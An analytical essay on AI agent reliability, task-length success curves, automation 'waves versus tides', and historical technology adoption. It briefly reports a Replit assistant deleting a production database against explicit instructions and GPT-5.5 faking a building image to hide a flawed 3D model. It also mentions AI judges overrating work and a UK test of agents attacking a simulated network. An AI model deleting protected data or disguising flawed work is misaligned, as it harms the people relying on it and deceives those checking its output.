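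Combining this rule with the half-life model shows how quickly the set of worthwhile tasks can grow. Suppose briefing takes ten minutes for any task, and checking takes a third as long as doing the task. While the agent's half-life is below about 50 minutes, no task is worth delegating, because short ones save less time than the briefing takes and long ones fail too often. When the half-life passes 50 minutes, tasks of about 34 minutes become worthwhile. When it reaches about 100 minutes, all tasks from about 18 minutes to just over two hours are worthwhile. If the half-life doubles every four months, a user would go in about that time from having no use for the agent to having a use for it several times a day. The gentler slope of METR's curve and differences between jobs would make the change more gradual.

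### When checking can stop

Checking costs 20 minutes of the one-hour example however good the agent becomes, so a second saving is possible when the person can stop. Let L be the full cost of a failure that nobody catches, including the time to redo the work. Leaving the work unchecked costs a + (1 − p)L on average, which is less than the cost with checking when:

1 − p < v / (L − H)

If an undetected failure wastes ten hours of the person's time, skipping the check saves time only when the agent fails less than 3.7% of the time, which means a reliability of about 96%. At that threshold, the person spends about 32 minutes per task with or without checking. As the agent improves further, the time per task falls towards ten minutes without checking but can never drop below 30 minutes with it. By not checking, the person can then hand over up to three times as many tasks in the same time.

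These two thresholds can be far apart. Starting from an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks, and whose horizon doubles every four months, the half-life model predicts 96% success on those tasks after about 17 months. METR's curve gives about 22 months, and a Weibull curve with k of 0.6 gives 28. The curves differ even more at higher success rates. Ord points out that the Weibull fit implies a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and that the data aren't enough to tell which is right. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort it.

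The loss from an undetected failure is also hard to estimate because it varies so much. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic. If one failure in a hundred wastes a thousand hours, that alone adds ten hours to the average loss. In the one-hour example, this would raise L from ten hours to 20 and the threshold for unchecked work from about 96% to 98%. A single widely known disaster could therefore lead people to resume checking an agent that is no worse than before.

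### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

A person who knew in advance which tasks an agent would fail could stop checking its work much earlier. An agent that always succeeds on a recognisable 60% of tasks may be worth more than one that fails at random on 10%, despite its lower average accuracy, because the person can hand over the 60% without checking the results. Whether retrying helps also depends on which tasks the agent fails. When a program can check the result, an agent that succeeds 25% of the time needs four attempts on average, if its failures are random. On the tasks that GPT-5 always failed, no number of attempts would have helped. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model on a personal website, plots an agent's cost per successful outcome against task length under both the constant and the falling failure rate.

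Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured reliability separately from accuracy. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They then tested the models with reworded instructions, deliberate tool failures and changed data formats, and had them rate their own confidence. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy improved substantially, but the combined reliability score rose only moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on the assistant tasks.

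The parts of the score improved unevenly. Recent models' stated confidence matched their success rates noticeably better on average. But to skip checking an agent's work, a person needs it to be more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong, and this did not noticeably improve on the assistant tasks. Most models coped well with broken tools, but many still succeeded or failed depending on how the researchers phrased the same request.

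The measure of consistency probably makes progress look slower than it is. It scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate over repeated runs. An agent scores 1 if it always fails or always succeeds, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A model that goes from always failing a task to occasionally succeeding therefore loses consistency, even though it has become more useful to anyone who can easily check the result. The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one harness on each. It is good evidence that a more accurate agent may still need supervision, but weaker evidence of how fast reliability is improving.

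### Chains of steps

Michael Kremer's 1993 article "The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development" models work in which one weak step spoils the rest. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In Kremer's model, the value of a product depends on the quality of every step multiplied together, so improving one step adds more value when the others are already good. If a job has ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time, raising one of them to 99% lifts the chance that the whole job succeeds by about 3.5 percentage points. If the other nine already succeed 99% of the time, the same improvement adds 8.2 points.

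A careful firm therefore loses more than a sloppy one by giving a step to an AI that gets it right 90% of the time, and should wait for a better AI. In their 2026 paper "O-Ring Automation", Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb add that a worker who hands over one step has more time for the others and does them better. Whether it pays to automate one step then depends on which others the firm automates. They conclude that firms may automate several steps at once even when machines improve smoothly.

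A test by the UK's AI Security Institute shows this multiplication clearly. An agent must take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. In results from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never reached the end, while Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts. Raising the average by a little over a third took the completion rate from zero to 30%, and an attacker who wanted control of the network would care about completion. With only ten attempts, Mythos Preview's true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

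### How people fill the gaps

People split a day's work into pieces, check it as they go and keep whatever the agent got right. An agent with a half-life of two hours has a 6% chance of completing an eight-hour task in one go. If the person divides the task into eight one-hour pieces and spends 30 minutes briefing and checking each one, the agent gets each piece right about 71% of the time. The whole job then takes the person about 6 hours 20 minutes, including redoing the failed pieces. At a half-life of four hours it takes about 5 hours 15 minutes, and at eight hours about 4 hours 40 minutes. Splitting the job replaces the abrupt rise in the table for the eight-hour task with a modest time saving that grows gradually.

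The reliability threshold is even lower when the person can use part of a failed attempt. If a failed attempt at the one-hour task still saves half the work, the person spends 30 minutes briefing and checking and 30 minutes on repairs, which is as long as doing the task alone. The person therefore loses no time even if the agent never fully succeeds, and any full success saves time.

Rabanser and colleagues make a related point, that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews the output before it takes effect. The objection is therefore strong for work that divides into pieces a person can check quickly, and for people who are already at the keyboard. People can start using agents for such work long before an agent can do the whole job, and use can grow smoothly.

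Splitting a long task into pieces helps less when the task doesn't divide easily. METR tries to choose such tasks for its suite, and its typical example is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. Nobody can write the brief for the fifth piece until the fourth is finished, so the person has to follow the work all the way through. Splitting also limits the time saved. If each round of briefing and checking takes half an hour, eight rounds take four hours however good the agent becomes. The person can spend less time than that only if an agent can take on the whole job.

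The objection fails where no person oversees the work, as with a customer-service agent that issues refunds or a process that runs overnight. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably would make a useful assistant but may be unacceptable in these settings. One of their examples is an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

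## Whether work becomes automatable in jumps or in a broad rise

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, and an agent's success rate on them falls steeply as they get longer. If all office work followed this pattern, AI could go from failing at nearly every task of a given length to completing most of them within two or three years. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech tested whether office work follows this pattern.

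Automation could arrive as a crashing wave or a rising tide. In a crashing wave, AI nearly always succeeds on short tasks and nearly always fails on long ones. Each improvement moves the boundary towards longer tasks, and those near it quickly go from impossible to easy. In a rising tide, AI succeeds about as often on long tasks as on short ones, and each improvement raises the success rate a little everywhere. In MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit*, Matthias Mertens, lead author of the paper that contrasts the two patterns, compares them to standing on a beach, where a wave suddenly knocks a few people over but a tide slowly rises around everyone.

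### How the researchers tested office work

O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, lists 18,786 tasks. The researchers used GPT-4 to select the 11,768 on which a language model might cut a worker's time by at least 10%. GPT-5 then turned nearly all of these into realistic scenarios of up to 150 words, each containing all the information needed to answer it. In a five-minute scenario, a restaurant's till has failed and a waiter must write three bills by hand, with the right discounts and taxes. In a one-week scenario, the task is to produce a nine-month training programme for future supervisors at a manufacturing firm.

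The researchers collected answers from 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and capped each answer at 700 words. They recruited raters with at least six months' experience in the occupation through Prolific, an online survey platform, and didn't tell them that AI had written the answers. Each rater scored five models' answers to a scenario from 1 (start from scratch) to 9 (better than an average worker's). A score of 7 or more means a manager would accept the answer without edits as minimally sufficient. Raters also estimated how long the scenario would take a person, nearly always after seeing the answers. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data because it failed quality checks.

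The July 2026 revision of the paper covers 60,845 ratings of answers to 12,078 scenarios, which represent 6,648 tasks. The median scenario would take a person 2.75 hours, and 60% of the answers scored 7 or more.

### A nearly flat curve

Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve as METR, with task length t in minutes:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27·log₁₀(t)

Making a task ten times longer lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27. If AI succeeds at a task 60% of the time, that lowers its success rate to about 53%.

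The slope varies between job families, which are O*NET's broad groups of occupations, but it isn't steep in any of them. It is steepest in personal care and service, at −0.39, followed by architecture and engineering, at −0.34. In 11 of the 22 families, the slope can't be distinguished from zero. Average success ranged from 50% on legal tasks to 69% on the written parts of installation, maintenance and repair. Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length, as we would expect from a rising tide.

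### Why success rises slowly while task length grows fast

The researchers then looked only at the best models of each quarter and added their release dates to the formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0.44 + 0.41·R − 0.31·log₁₀(t)

R is the number of years between the start of 2023 and the model's release. By this formula, the success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 71% in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same 15 months, the length of task that the best models completed 60% of the time rose from 1.5 hours to about 67 hours. It doubled every 2.7 months, compared with about every four months in METR's data.

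Both figures come from the same curve. A year of progress adds 0.41 to the log-odds of success, and task length matters so little that a task would have to be about 21 times longer to cancel that gain. On a curve as steep as METR's, a task only 1.6 times longer would cancel the same gain, and the horizon would take about a year and a half to double. Mertens and colleagues note that on an almost flat curve, an improvement too small to automate anything could produce a very short doubling time, so they prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

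Doubling times are therefore a poor way to compare curves with different slopes, and the yearly gain in log-odds is a better one. That gain is 0.41 in the MIT data and about 1.8 in METR's, given METR's slope of 0.6 per doubling and a doubling every four months. At the MIT rate, a task that AI completes 10% of the time would take nearly 11 years to reach 90%. At METR's rate it would take about two and a half years, so even METR's wave would pass over tasks of a given length gradually.

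The MIT researchers project that, if the trend continues, AI will succeed on most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. For work of superior quality, the range is 78% to 91%. They call this an upper bound because developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power as quickly. But the trend rests on only six quarters of data, and progress could also speed up. On the Epoch index, the frontier stayed on its trend line for the ten months after the study's newest models came out.

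### Why METR's curve is steeper

Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's original data and got a slope of −1.08 per tenfold increase in length, four times as steep as the slope from their own data. METR's average slope is −0.6 per doubling, or about −2.0 per tenfold increase. The two estimates for METR's data probably differ because METR fits a curve to each model separately, and a single curve fitted to weak and strong models together is flatter. This affects the MIT curves less, since the researchers also fitted each model separately and found few curves that were much steeper.

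The table shows how much the slope matters for an AI that completes half of all one-hour tasks.

| Fall in log-odds per tenfold length | 6-minute tasks | 1-hour tasks | 10-hour tasks | 100-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 (MIT) | 57% | 50% | 43% | 37% |
| 1.08 (MIT's fit to METR's data) | 75% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 2.0 (METR's average) | 88% | 50% | 12% | 2% |

One possible reason for the gap is that METR's suite includes trivial tasks that take a person seconds, which AI almost always gets right. But dropping the shortest tasks only changed the slope of METR's data from −1.08 to −0.99. Another possible reason is that the MIT raters guessed how long tasks would take, whereas METR times people on most of its tasks. Random errors in the guesses would flatten the curve, but the researchers calculate that the typical guess would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn a slope of −1.08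 into −0.27. That makes careless guessing an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a systematic bias, such as raters exaggerating how long the bigger jobs take.

The researchers think the kind of work may be a more important reason. A program marks METR's tasks as right or wrong, while a training plan can be acceptable in many forms. They suggest a simple model of why this might matter, in which a task requires a chain of linked steps and the AI fails if it makes a fatal mistake before the end. The curve is steep if longer tasks have much longer chains, and flat if they mostly have more separate parts. But in their formula, the curve is also flat if the number of steps the AI manages before failing varies widely from task to task, and the data aren't enough to tell these causes apart. They offer the model as only one possible explanation.

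Occupation alone can't explain the difference. Computer and mathematical jobs had a slope of −0.29 in the MIT data, based on 5,755 ratings, which is hardly steeper than the average. So the way a test poses and marks the work seems to matter more than the field. Mistakes in a software task matter much less when a person judges the response to a written scenario than when the program has to run.

The written format may also shrink the difference between long and short tasks. GPT-5 was told to write scenarios that a good answer could cover in three pages, and the models' answers were limited to 700 words. Designing a training programme takes a person a week partly because they have to talk to managers, find out what the budget allows and win over the union. An answer of a page or so skips those steps. Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit should have hurt the long tasks most and made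 the curve steeper. But the limit could also have flattened the curve if raters judged a week's work by what could reasonably fit on a page.

### Critics of the grading

Fortune (2026) likened the models in the first version of the study to a "disenchanted intern" who meets the minimum standard but needs someone else to polish the work. On that version's curves, an answer to a task of median length was minimally sufficient about 60% of the time, of average quality 49% of the time and of superior quality about a quarter of the time. The quality required greatly affects how much work AI can take over, but it doesn't explain the flat curve, because the slopes for average and superior work were just as flat or flatter.

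The Substack post *Rising Tides* raises other objections. Its author is a self-described layperson who drafted it with Claude, so it carries little authority, but some of the points are good. Raters may have been tired, or more lenient with answers on long tasks. People on Prolific often evaluate AI output, and the raters probably guessed they were reading it. GPT-4 also chose tasks under instructions to count technology that might be on sale within 12 to 24 months, so the sample partly reflects its forecasts.

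The paper contains partial answers to these objections. The slope was −0.27 both for raters who passed all four attention checks and for those who failed one, so inattention probably didn't flatten the curve. The slope was −0.36 for early raters, who saw the models' answers in a fixed order, and −0.24 after the researchers randomised the order. Neither result rules out leniency towards long tasks, since attentive raters can be lenient too. A better check would be to have people do some of the long tasks and ask raters to compare the results with the AI's answers without knowing which was which.

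### What a flat average can hide

The study measures success rates for groups of tasks, and a group's rate can rise slowly while single tasks change abruptly. Suppose AI always succeeds on 60 out of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 40, and both groups have the same mix of task lengths. The curve of success rate against task length is then flat at 60%. If AI learns ten more tasks in the next year, the average rises to 70%, which looks like a tide. But each of those ten tasks has gone from certain failure to certain success, which the people who do them would experience as a wave.

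This case would look the same in the MIT data as one in which every task improves by ten points. For each scenario, one rater scored one answer from each of five models, so the data don't show how often a given model would succeed on repeated attempts at the same scenario. METR's repeated runs, which mostly ended the same way each time, suggest that mixed results are the exception.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to go from performing poorly to outperforming workers on a narrow set of tasks within a year. Their evidence supports this for whole job families, most of which improved by similar amounts. The evidence is much weaker for a single task, such as drafting one type of contract, and people usually decide whether to use AI one task at a time.

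### When employers demand 95%

A broad rise in success can also produce sudden adoption if employers all wait for the same high standard. The table uses the MIT formula to estimate when the best models would reach three success rates. It extends a trend that ends in 2025 by up to six years, so the gaps between the dates are more informative than the dates themselves.

| Length of task | 80% success | 90% success | 95% success |
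|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | early 2026 | early 2028 | late 2029 |
| 1 hour | mid-2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| 8 hours | spring 2027 | spring 2029 | early 2031 |
| 40 hours | late 2027 | autumn 2029 | mid-2031 |

If every employer insists on 95% success, tasks from ten minutes to a full working week all qualify within about 21 months of one another. The same range would take about 32 months at METR's rate of one doubling every four months. The flat curve makes success rise slowly, but it also shortens the time between AI becoming good enough at short tasks and at long ones. Workers might see several years of modest improvement with little effect on their jobs, and then see employers automate short and long tasks at nearly the same time.

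However, employers' standards differ, which spreads out adoption. By the same formula, a firm that accepts 80% could hand over one-hour tasks almost four years before a firm that needs 95%. For many firms, the standard also depends on how much it costs to check the work, as in the delegation rule.

Automation depends on cost as well as success rates. Thompson (2026), who leads the lab and is an author of the study, argues in *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI* that even when AI can do a job, firms will automate it only once AI costs less than the worker. According to the study, connecting a model to a firm's own information and systems can also be expensive, especially for small firms. If these costs fell, adoption could surge while success rates hardly changed.

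### Whole projects instead of written answers

Other tests evaluate finished products instead of written answers. In GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, professionals compare AI's work with that of an experienced person in the same occupation. Mertens and colleagues note that it covers about a tenth as many occupations as their own work. Its main figure is the share of tasks on which the AI does at least as well as the professional. Tracking that share over time can show how fast the average is rising, but not whether success falls steeply with task length, so it doesn't show whether work becomes automatable in jumps or in a broad rise.

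The Remote Labor Index is a much harsher test than the MIT study. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, its 240 projects came from 358 Upwork freelancers, who had already been paid a median of $200 for work that took a median of 11.5 hours. An agent gets the brief and the client's files and must produce finished drawings, videos, 3D models or web apps. Human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as the freelancer's. The index excludes physical work and jobs that involve talking to the client.

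*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test that October, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The MIT formula gives the best models of that summer a success rate of about 65% on written tasks of the same median length, 11.5 hours. MIT FutureTech's own press release, *New MIT research overturns prior view*, mentions that AI fails at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. The success rates can differ this much because a freelance project requires specialised software, many files and a result comparable to paid professional work. The number of hours a job takes a human is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is for AI, unless the jobs being compared are otherwise alike.

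Scores on the index have since risen quickly. Before the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 4.2%, about a quarter of Claude Fable 5's score. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, slightly above the Center for AI Safety's 15.8%. The 16.1% is based on 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the judges had seen the rest. Even if Fable 5 had failed all the missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%.

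The judges have to be people, because AI judges scored the work far too high, giving GPT-5.5 almost three times its true score and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was flawed, and a judge could only catch this by opening the 3D model. A firm that relied on AI to check such work could conclude that a model had become good enough to use well before it had.

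The best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months. That is a gain of roughly 2 in log-odds, or 3 a year, which is about seven times the MIT rate. This looks like the bottom of a crashing wave across many kinds of freelance work at once. The evidence is still thin, because a score of 2.5% means about six successful projects and part of the gain came from better harnesses. The next year of scores should be more informative, because the two rates soon lead to very different scores. If the best agent improves at the rate of the MIT study, it will succeed on about 22% of the projects in mid-2027. At the index's recent rate, it will pass 50% early in 2027 and reach nearly 80% by the middle of the year.

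## Earlier technologies that improved steadily and were adopted suddenly

Older technologies are a useful test of the claim that steady improvement leads to a burst of use. Their adoption curves are complete, while AI is too new at work to have one, and historians know a good deal about what else was changing as people adopted them. These earlier cases support the claim, but less clearly than its popular versions suggest.

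Use of a new technology typically follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last holdouts join. Paul Geroski's survey *Models of Technology Diffusion* (2000) describes two main explanations. In the epidemic model, a lack of information about the tool holds people back. In the threshold model, which economists usually call the probit model, people differ in their goals and abilities, so the tool becomes worth having at different times for different people.

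### Two ways to get an S-curve

The economic historian Paul David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, traces the epidemic model to Edwin Mansfield, who in 1961 wanted a reason for the S-curves he saw in industrial machinery. Let S be the share of potential users who have adopted. If people meet at random, the chance that a meeting brings together a user and a non-user is proportional to S(1 − S). If n measures how readily such meetings produce new users, then:

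dS/dt = n·S(1 − S)

Adoption grows slowly at first because there are few users to spread the news, and slowly at the end because there are few people left to tell. The result is a logistic curve, which Epoch also fits to benchmark scores, with time in place of capability. Going from 10% to 90% adoption takes about 4.4/n years, where n is the early growth rate per year.

In this model, use of a tool can grow slowly for years and then surge even though the tool never changes. A surge is therefore weak evidence that a tool has just become good enough.

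In the threshold model, by contrast, everybody may know about the tool from the start, and adoption spreads because something changes, such as the tool's quality, its price or the cost of the alternative. If most people's thresholds are close to a middle value and the tool improves steadily, adoption again follows an S-curve.

David describes a third process that produces the same curve. Firms that use a cheaper method earn more, reinvest the profits and outgrow their rivals, so the method's share of output follows a logistic curve even if no firm ever switches. Because different processes can produce the same curve, identifying the cause requires knowing who adopted first and what changed just before they did.

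Hybrid corn, which American farmers took up from the 1930s, shows how a combined adoption curve can mislead. In 1957 Zvi Griliches fitted a logistic curve to the adoption of hybrid corn in each state and argued that profit determined how fast farmers switched. Stokey (2021) notes in *Technology Diffusion* that breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, so some states could start years after others. David points out that a curve for all the states together would be much more drawn out than the curves of single states. Anyone who judged the seed by the combined curve would underestimate how profitable it was.

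Farms also differed within each state. To get the full yield from hybrid seed, a farmer needed fertiliser, perhaps a new well, more weeding and enough credit to survive a bad harvest, so even a farmer who knew all about hybrid corn could have good reason not to plant it.

### The mechanical reaper

David developed the threshold model in a 1966 study of the reaper, a horse-drawn machine that cuts grain. Obed Hussey sold his first reaper in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick patented his own the next year, but farmers didn't buy them in large numbers until the mid-1850s. In *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*, Rhodes (2016) reports that the McCormicks sold two machines in 1840, 29 in 1843 and more than 5,000 in 1859.

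David argued that most farms had been too small. A reaper costs about the same to own whether it cuts ten acres or a hundred, while the wages it saves grow with the acreage. It starts to pay when the two are equal:

threshold acreage = cP / (wm)

Here P is the price of the machine, c is the fraction of that price lost each year to wear and interest, w is the daily wage, and m is the days of labour saved per acre. Suppose a reaper costs $155 and lasts ten years, and the interest rate is 6%. On average the owner has half the price tied up, so c is 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13 and the machine costs about $20 a year. If it saves half a day's work per acre at a dollar a day, it pays on farms with at least 40 acres of grain. At a price of $120 and a wage of $1.25, it pays from 25 acres. McCormick charged roughly these two prices in the Shenandoah Valley in the early 1850s and in 1855, according to *Pre-Frontier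 Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*, a student paper. The other numbers are invented.

David thought wages were the main cause of the change. Railway building drew workers away from Midwestern farms, which made labour more expensive relative to machines. Farms were also getting larger as grain growing moved west. According to the student paper, David estimated that at the beginning of the 1850s a farmer needed about 46 acres of grain to make a machine worth buying, 21 more than the average farm had. Over the next four years the gap shrank to 5 acres.

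That seemingly modest change can have a large effect on sales. If grain acreage followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 acres, about 4% of farms were large enough to justify a reaper when the gap was 21 acres, and about 34% were when it was 5 acres. The same 16-acre drop a little earlier, from 37 to 21, would have raised the share only from 0.1% to 4%.

Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, replaced David's average farm with the whole range of farm sizes in Ontario. He found a critical region in which changes in wages or farm size that had previously made little difference suddenly had a much greater effect on the number of reapers. His estimates followed the actual spread of the machines, which came about a decade later in Canada than in the United States. He ranked the causes differently from David, with better reaper design first,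 then the scale of farming, and wages and machine prices last.

### What later historians disputed

Alan Olmstead disputed both David's numbers and his assumptions about the farm. Olmstead (1975), in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*, revised two of David's inputs and got a threshold about twice as high. After a critic found an arithmetic error, Olmstead (1979), in *The Diffusion of the Reaper*, put the increase at about 93% and stood by his conclusion. The threshold is this sensitive because, under the formula, a machine that lasts five years instead of ten, bought with a loan at 10% instead of 6%, costs almost twice as much a year.

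Many farmers in the 1850s shared or hired reapers, which helps explain that decade's sales even if the threshold was near 90 acres. In a random sample of McCormick's sales ledgers, Olmstead found that groups of farmers had bought 24% of the reapers sold in 1854 and 23% of those sold in 1859. Others hired one, at 50 to 75 cents an acre in 1852. Two neighbours with 23 acres each could reach David's threshold together, and a farmer who hired by the acre had no machine to pay off.

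*Beyond the Threshold* (Olmstead and Rhode, 1995) later found surprisingly many small farmers among the early buyers, and concluded that local markets and exchanges for reaper services had helped the machine spread quickly. Pomfret looked for signs that renting and sharing undermined his own model in Canada and found none. Most AI services today are closer to the hired reaper, since customers pay by the month or by use. The threshold for adopting them depends less on the size of the customer and more on the quality of the output, the time needed to check it, and the work of fitting the tool into a business.

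The third dispute was about how much the reaper had improved. David had assumed that it changed little between 1833 and the 1870s. Olmstead objected that the prototypes of the 1830s were crude, heavy and unreliable. Rhodes writes that McCormick's company had helped to obscure this by advertising the reaper as the finished invention of one man. Self-raking models, which needed one operator instead of two, came later, and by 1864 they made up two-thirds of McCormick's output. In his 2003 paper, David himself lists the improvements McCormick patented in 1845 among the conditions for wider adoption.

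If design mattered most, the reaper is a closer parallel to AI than David's original account suggests. But there is no yearly measure of reaper quality to show that it rose steadily, and other changes could also have contributed to the surge. The Crimean War pushed up wheat prices, which gave farmers more cash and a reason to plant more. McCormick had also moved to Chicago in 1847 and built a large sales network, which would be an important factor under the epidemic model. There is good evidence that thresholds mattered, but it can't show that one threshold caused the surge.

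### Tractors and the decline of the horse

Horses pulled the reaper, and some farmers put off buying one because they had too few horses. Much better counts exist for the tractor, which did replace the horse. The figures in the table come from the Census Bureau's *Historical Statistics of the United States*.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Tractors on US farms |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 24.2 million | about 1,000 |
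| 1920 | 25.7 million | 0.2 million |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 0.9 million |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 1.6 million |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 3.4 million |
| 1960 | 3.1 million | 4.7 million |

White writes in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that horses and mules were the dominant source of farm power at the start of the twentieth century and have since all but disappeared. The table shows a gradual, fairly steady decline, with farms losing 6.6 million animals in the 1920s, 4.6 million in the 1930s, 6.7 million in the 1940s and 4.7 million in the 1950s.

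In "Frictionless Technology Diffusion" (2014), Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri explained the pace of tractor adoption with a version of the threshold model. Their model predicted a slow spread even though it left out ignorance and lack of credit, the obstacles economists often suspect when adoption is slow. Farmers had a reason to wait because tractors kept getting better. More importantly, horses required more labour than tractors, so they became uneconomic only when wages rose. Farm wages slumped in the Depression and climbed steeply in the 1940s, the decade in which farmers added the most tractors.

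Early tractors could also do only part of the horse's job. They ploughed well but couldn't easily weed between rows of growing corn or cotton, so a farmer who bought one still had to keep a team of horses. International Harvester's Farmall, introduced in 1924, could do both. Replacing horses freed land as well as saving labour, because a mature farm horse needed about three acres of crops a year for feed, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001), another study by Olmstead and Rhode. A farmer whose tractor could replace four horses therefore gained about 12 acres to grow something else.

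Even if a model without obstacles to adoption matches the data, obstacles may still have existed. The model's inputs also depend partly on the tractor, since larger farms bought tractors sooner but tractors also made farms somewhat larger. And the number of horses lags behind farmers' decisions. A horse can work for many years, so a decision to stop breeding horses would show up in the census over the following decade.

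### Jones's essay on horses and chess

The best-known recent version of this analogy is "Horses", a short essay published in December 2025 by Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic. He says that after the first steam engines appeared around 1700, engines improved by about 20% a decade for two hundred years, and that for the first 120 years this made no difference to horses. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared. He argues that engines improved steadily but came to match horses suddenly.

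His dates don't match the federal figures. The number of farm horses and mules fell by 59% between 1930 and 1950. It took about 45 years to fall by almost 90%, from its peak of 26.5 million in 1915 until 1960. These figures leave out horses in towns, which cars and lorries replaced earlier, so including them would probably make the decline look even longer.

His claim about engines is right on average. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 turned roughly half a percent of the energy in its coal into useful work, and the best steam engines of about 1900 managed nearly 20%. That is a nearly 40-fold gain, close to the 38-fold gain that growth of 20% a decade would produce over two centuries. But the improvement was uneven. James Watt's separate condenser alone cut coal use by well over half.

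Weight and expense, rather than fuel efficiency, kept steam engines from replacing horses for ordinary fieldwork on most farms. Steam increased the demand for horses, because railways opened new farmland and created freight to haul to the station. The number of horses and mules on American farms rose from about 4 million in 1840 to 26 million in 1915. Petrol-powered machines eventually replaced them.

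Jones's second example is chess. He says that computers have gained about 50 points a year since 1985 on the Elo scale, which chess players use to rate their strength, and that a grandmaster who could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would lose 90% ten years later. If a player is rated D points above an opponent, the Elo formula gives:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

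Counting a draw as half a point, a grandmaster with an expected score of 90% has a lead of about 382 rating points. For that score to fall to 10%, the rating gap must shift by about 763 points, which takes about 15 years at 50 points a year. After ten years, the grandmaster's expected score would be about 34%.

Actual ratings come closer to Jones's claim, but partly because of one large jump. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, uses the list kept by the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which has long rated programs from thousands of games on standard hardware. The top program's rating rose by about 620 points between 2000 and 2010, which would cut the grandmaster's score from 90% to 20%. Almost half of that gain came between 2007 and 2008, when the leading entry combined a new program with a much faster computer. AI Impacts counts this jump as about four years of normal progress.

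Jones's starting point is also wrong, because by 2000 the best players had already lost the big lead he gives them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and in 2000 a program called Junior scored half the available points against leading grandmasters at a tournament in Dortmund. Chess does support a milder version of his argument, because the expected score, like the success rate on a single task, moves fastest near 50%, though the change still took many years.

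Jones's own job is a better example of sudden change. In 2024 he and other long-serving colleagues answered about 4,000 questions a month from new employees. In December Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, four-fifths of the questions Jones used to get had stopped coming, and Claude was answering about 30,000 a month. That is more than seven times the old number, so most were probably questions nobody would have bothered a colleague with. But this is one task at the company that makes Claude, where employees could try it with almost no expense or effort, whereas farmers had to buy a tractor and learn to maintain it.

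### Digital cameras

Digital cameras, Mollick's example, have a widely understood measure of quality, the number of pixels. In 1975 Steven Sasson, an engineer at Kodak, built a camera that recorded 10,000 pixels. Apple's QuickTake of 1994 recorded about 0.3 million, and by 1999 consumers could buy cameras with 2 million. A sharp six-by-four-inch print, at the printing standard of 300 dots per inch, needs 1,800 × 1,200 pixels, or about 2.2 million. That threshold doesn't depend on sales figures, so it avoids the circularity of Mollick's crossings.

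Japan's camera makers, which dominated the market, shipped about 5 million digital cameras in 1999, 10 million in 2000, 15 million in 2001, 25 million in 2002 and 43 million in 2003. Digital cameras overtook film cameras in 2002, and by 2005 shipments of film cameras had fallen to about 5 million. The switch took roughly five years after 25 years of improvement, which fits the threshold explanation well.

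Digital camera sales grew by 44% to 102% a year for four years, with no jump when cameras reached 2 million pixels. Over the same period, prices fell, memory cards got bigger and more homes acquired a computer to store the pictures. Buyers probably had several thresholds, of which sharpness was only one.

The later history of digital cameras shows how much ease of use can matter. Shipments peaked at about 120 million around 2010 and fell to about 9 million in 2020, although the cameras kept getting better. Phones took worse pictures, but people always had their phones with them, and the pictures were good enough for most purposes.

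### Electric motors that waited for new factories

A tool can also work well for decades before most firms get much out of it. "The Dynamo and the Computer" (David, 1990) describes the best-known case, the electric motor. Factory owners could buy practical motors in the 1880s, but motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and reached about half only around 1919.

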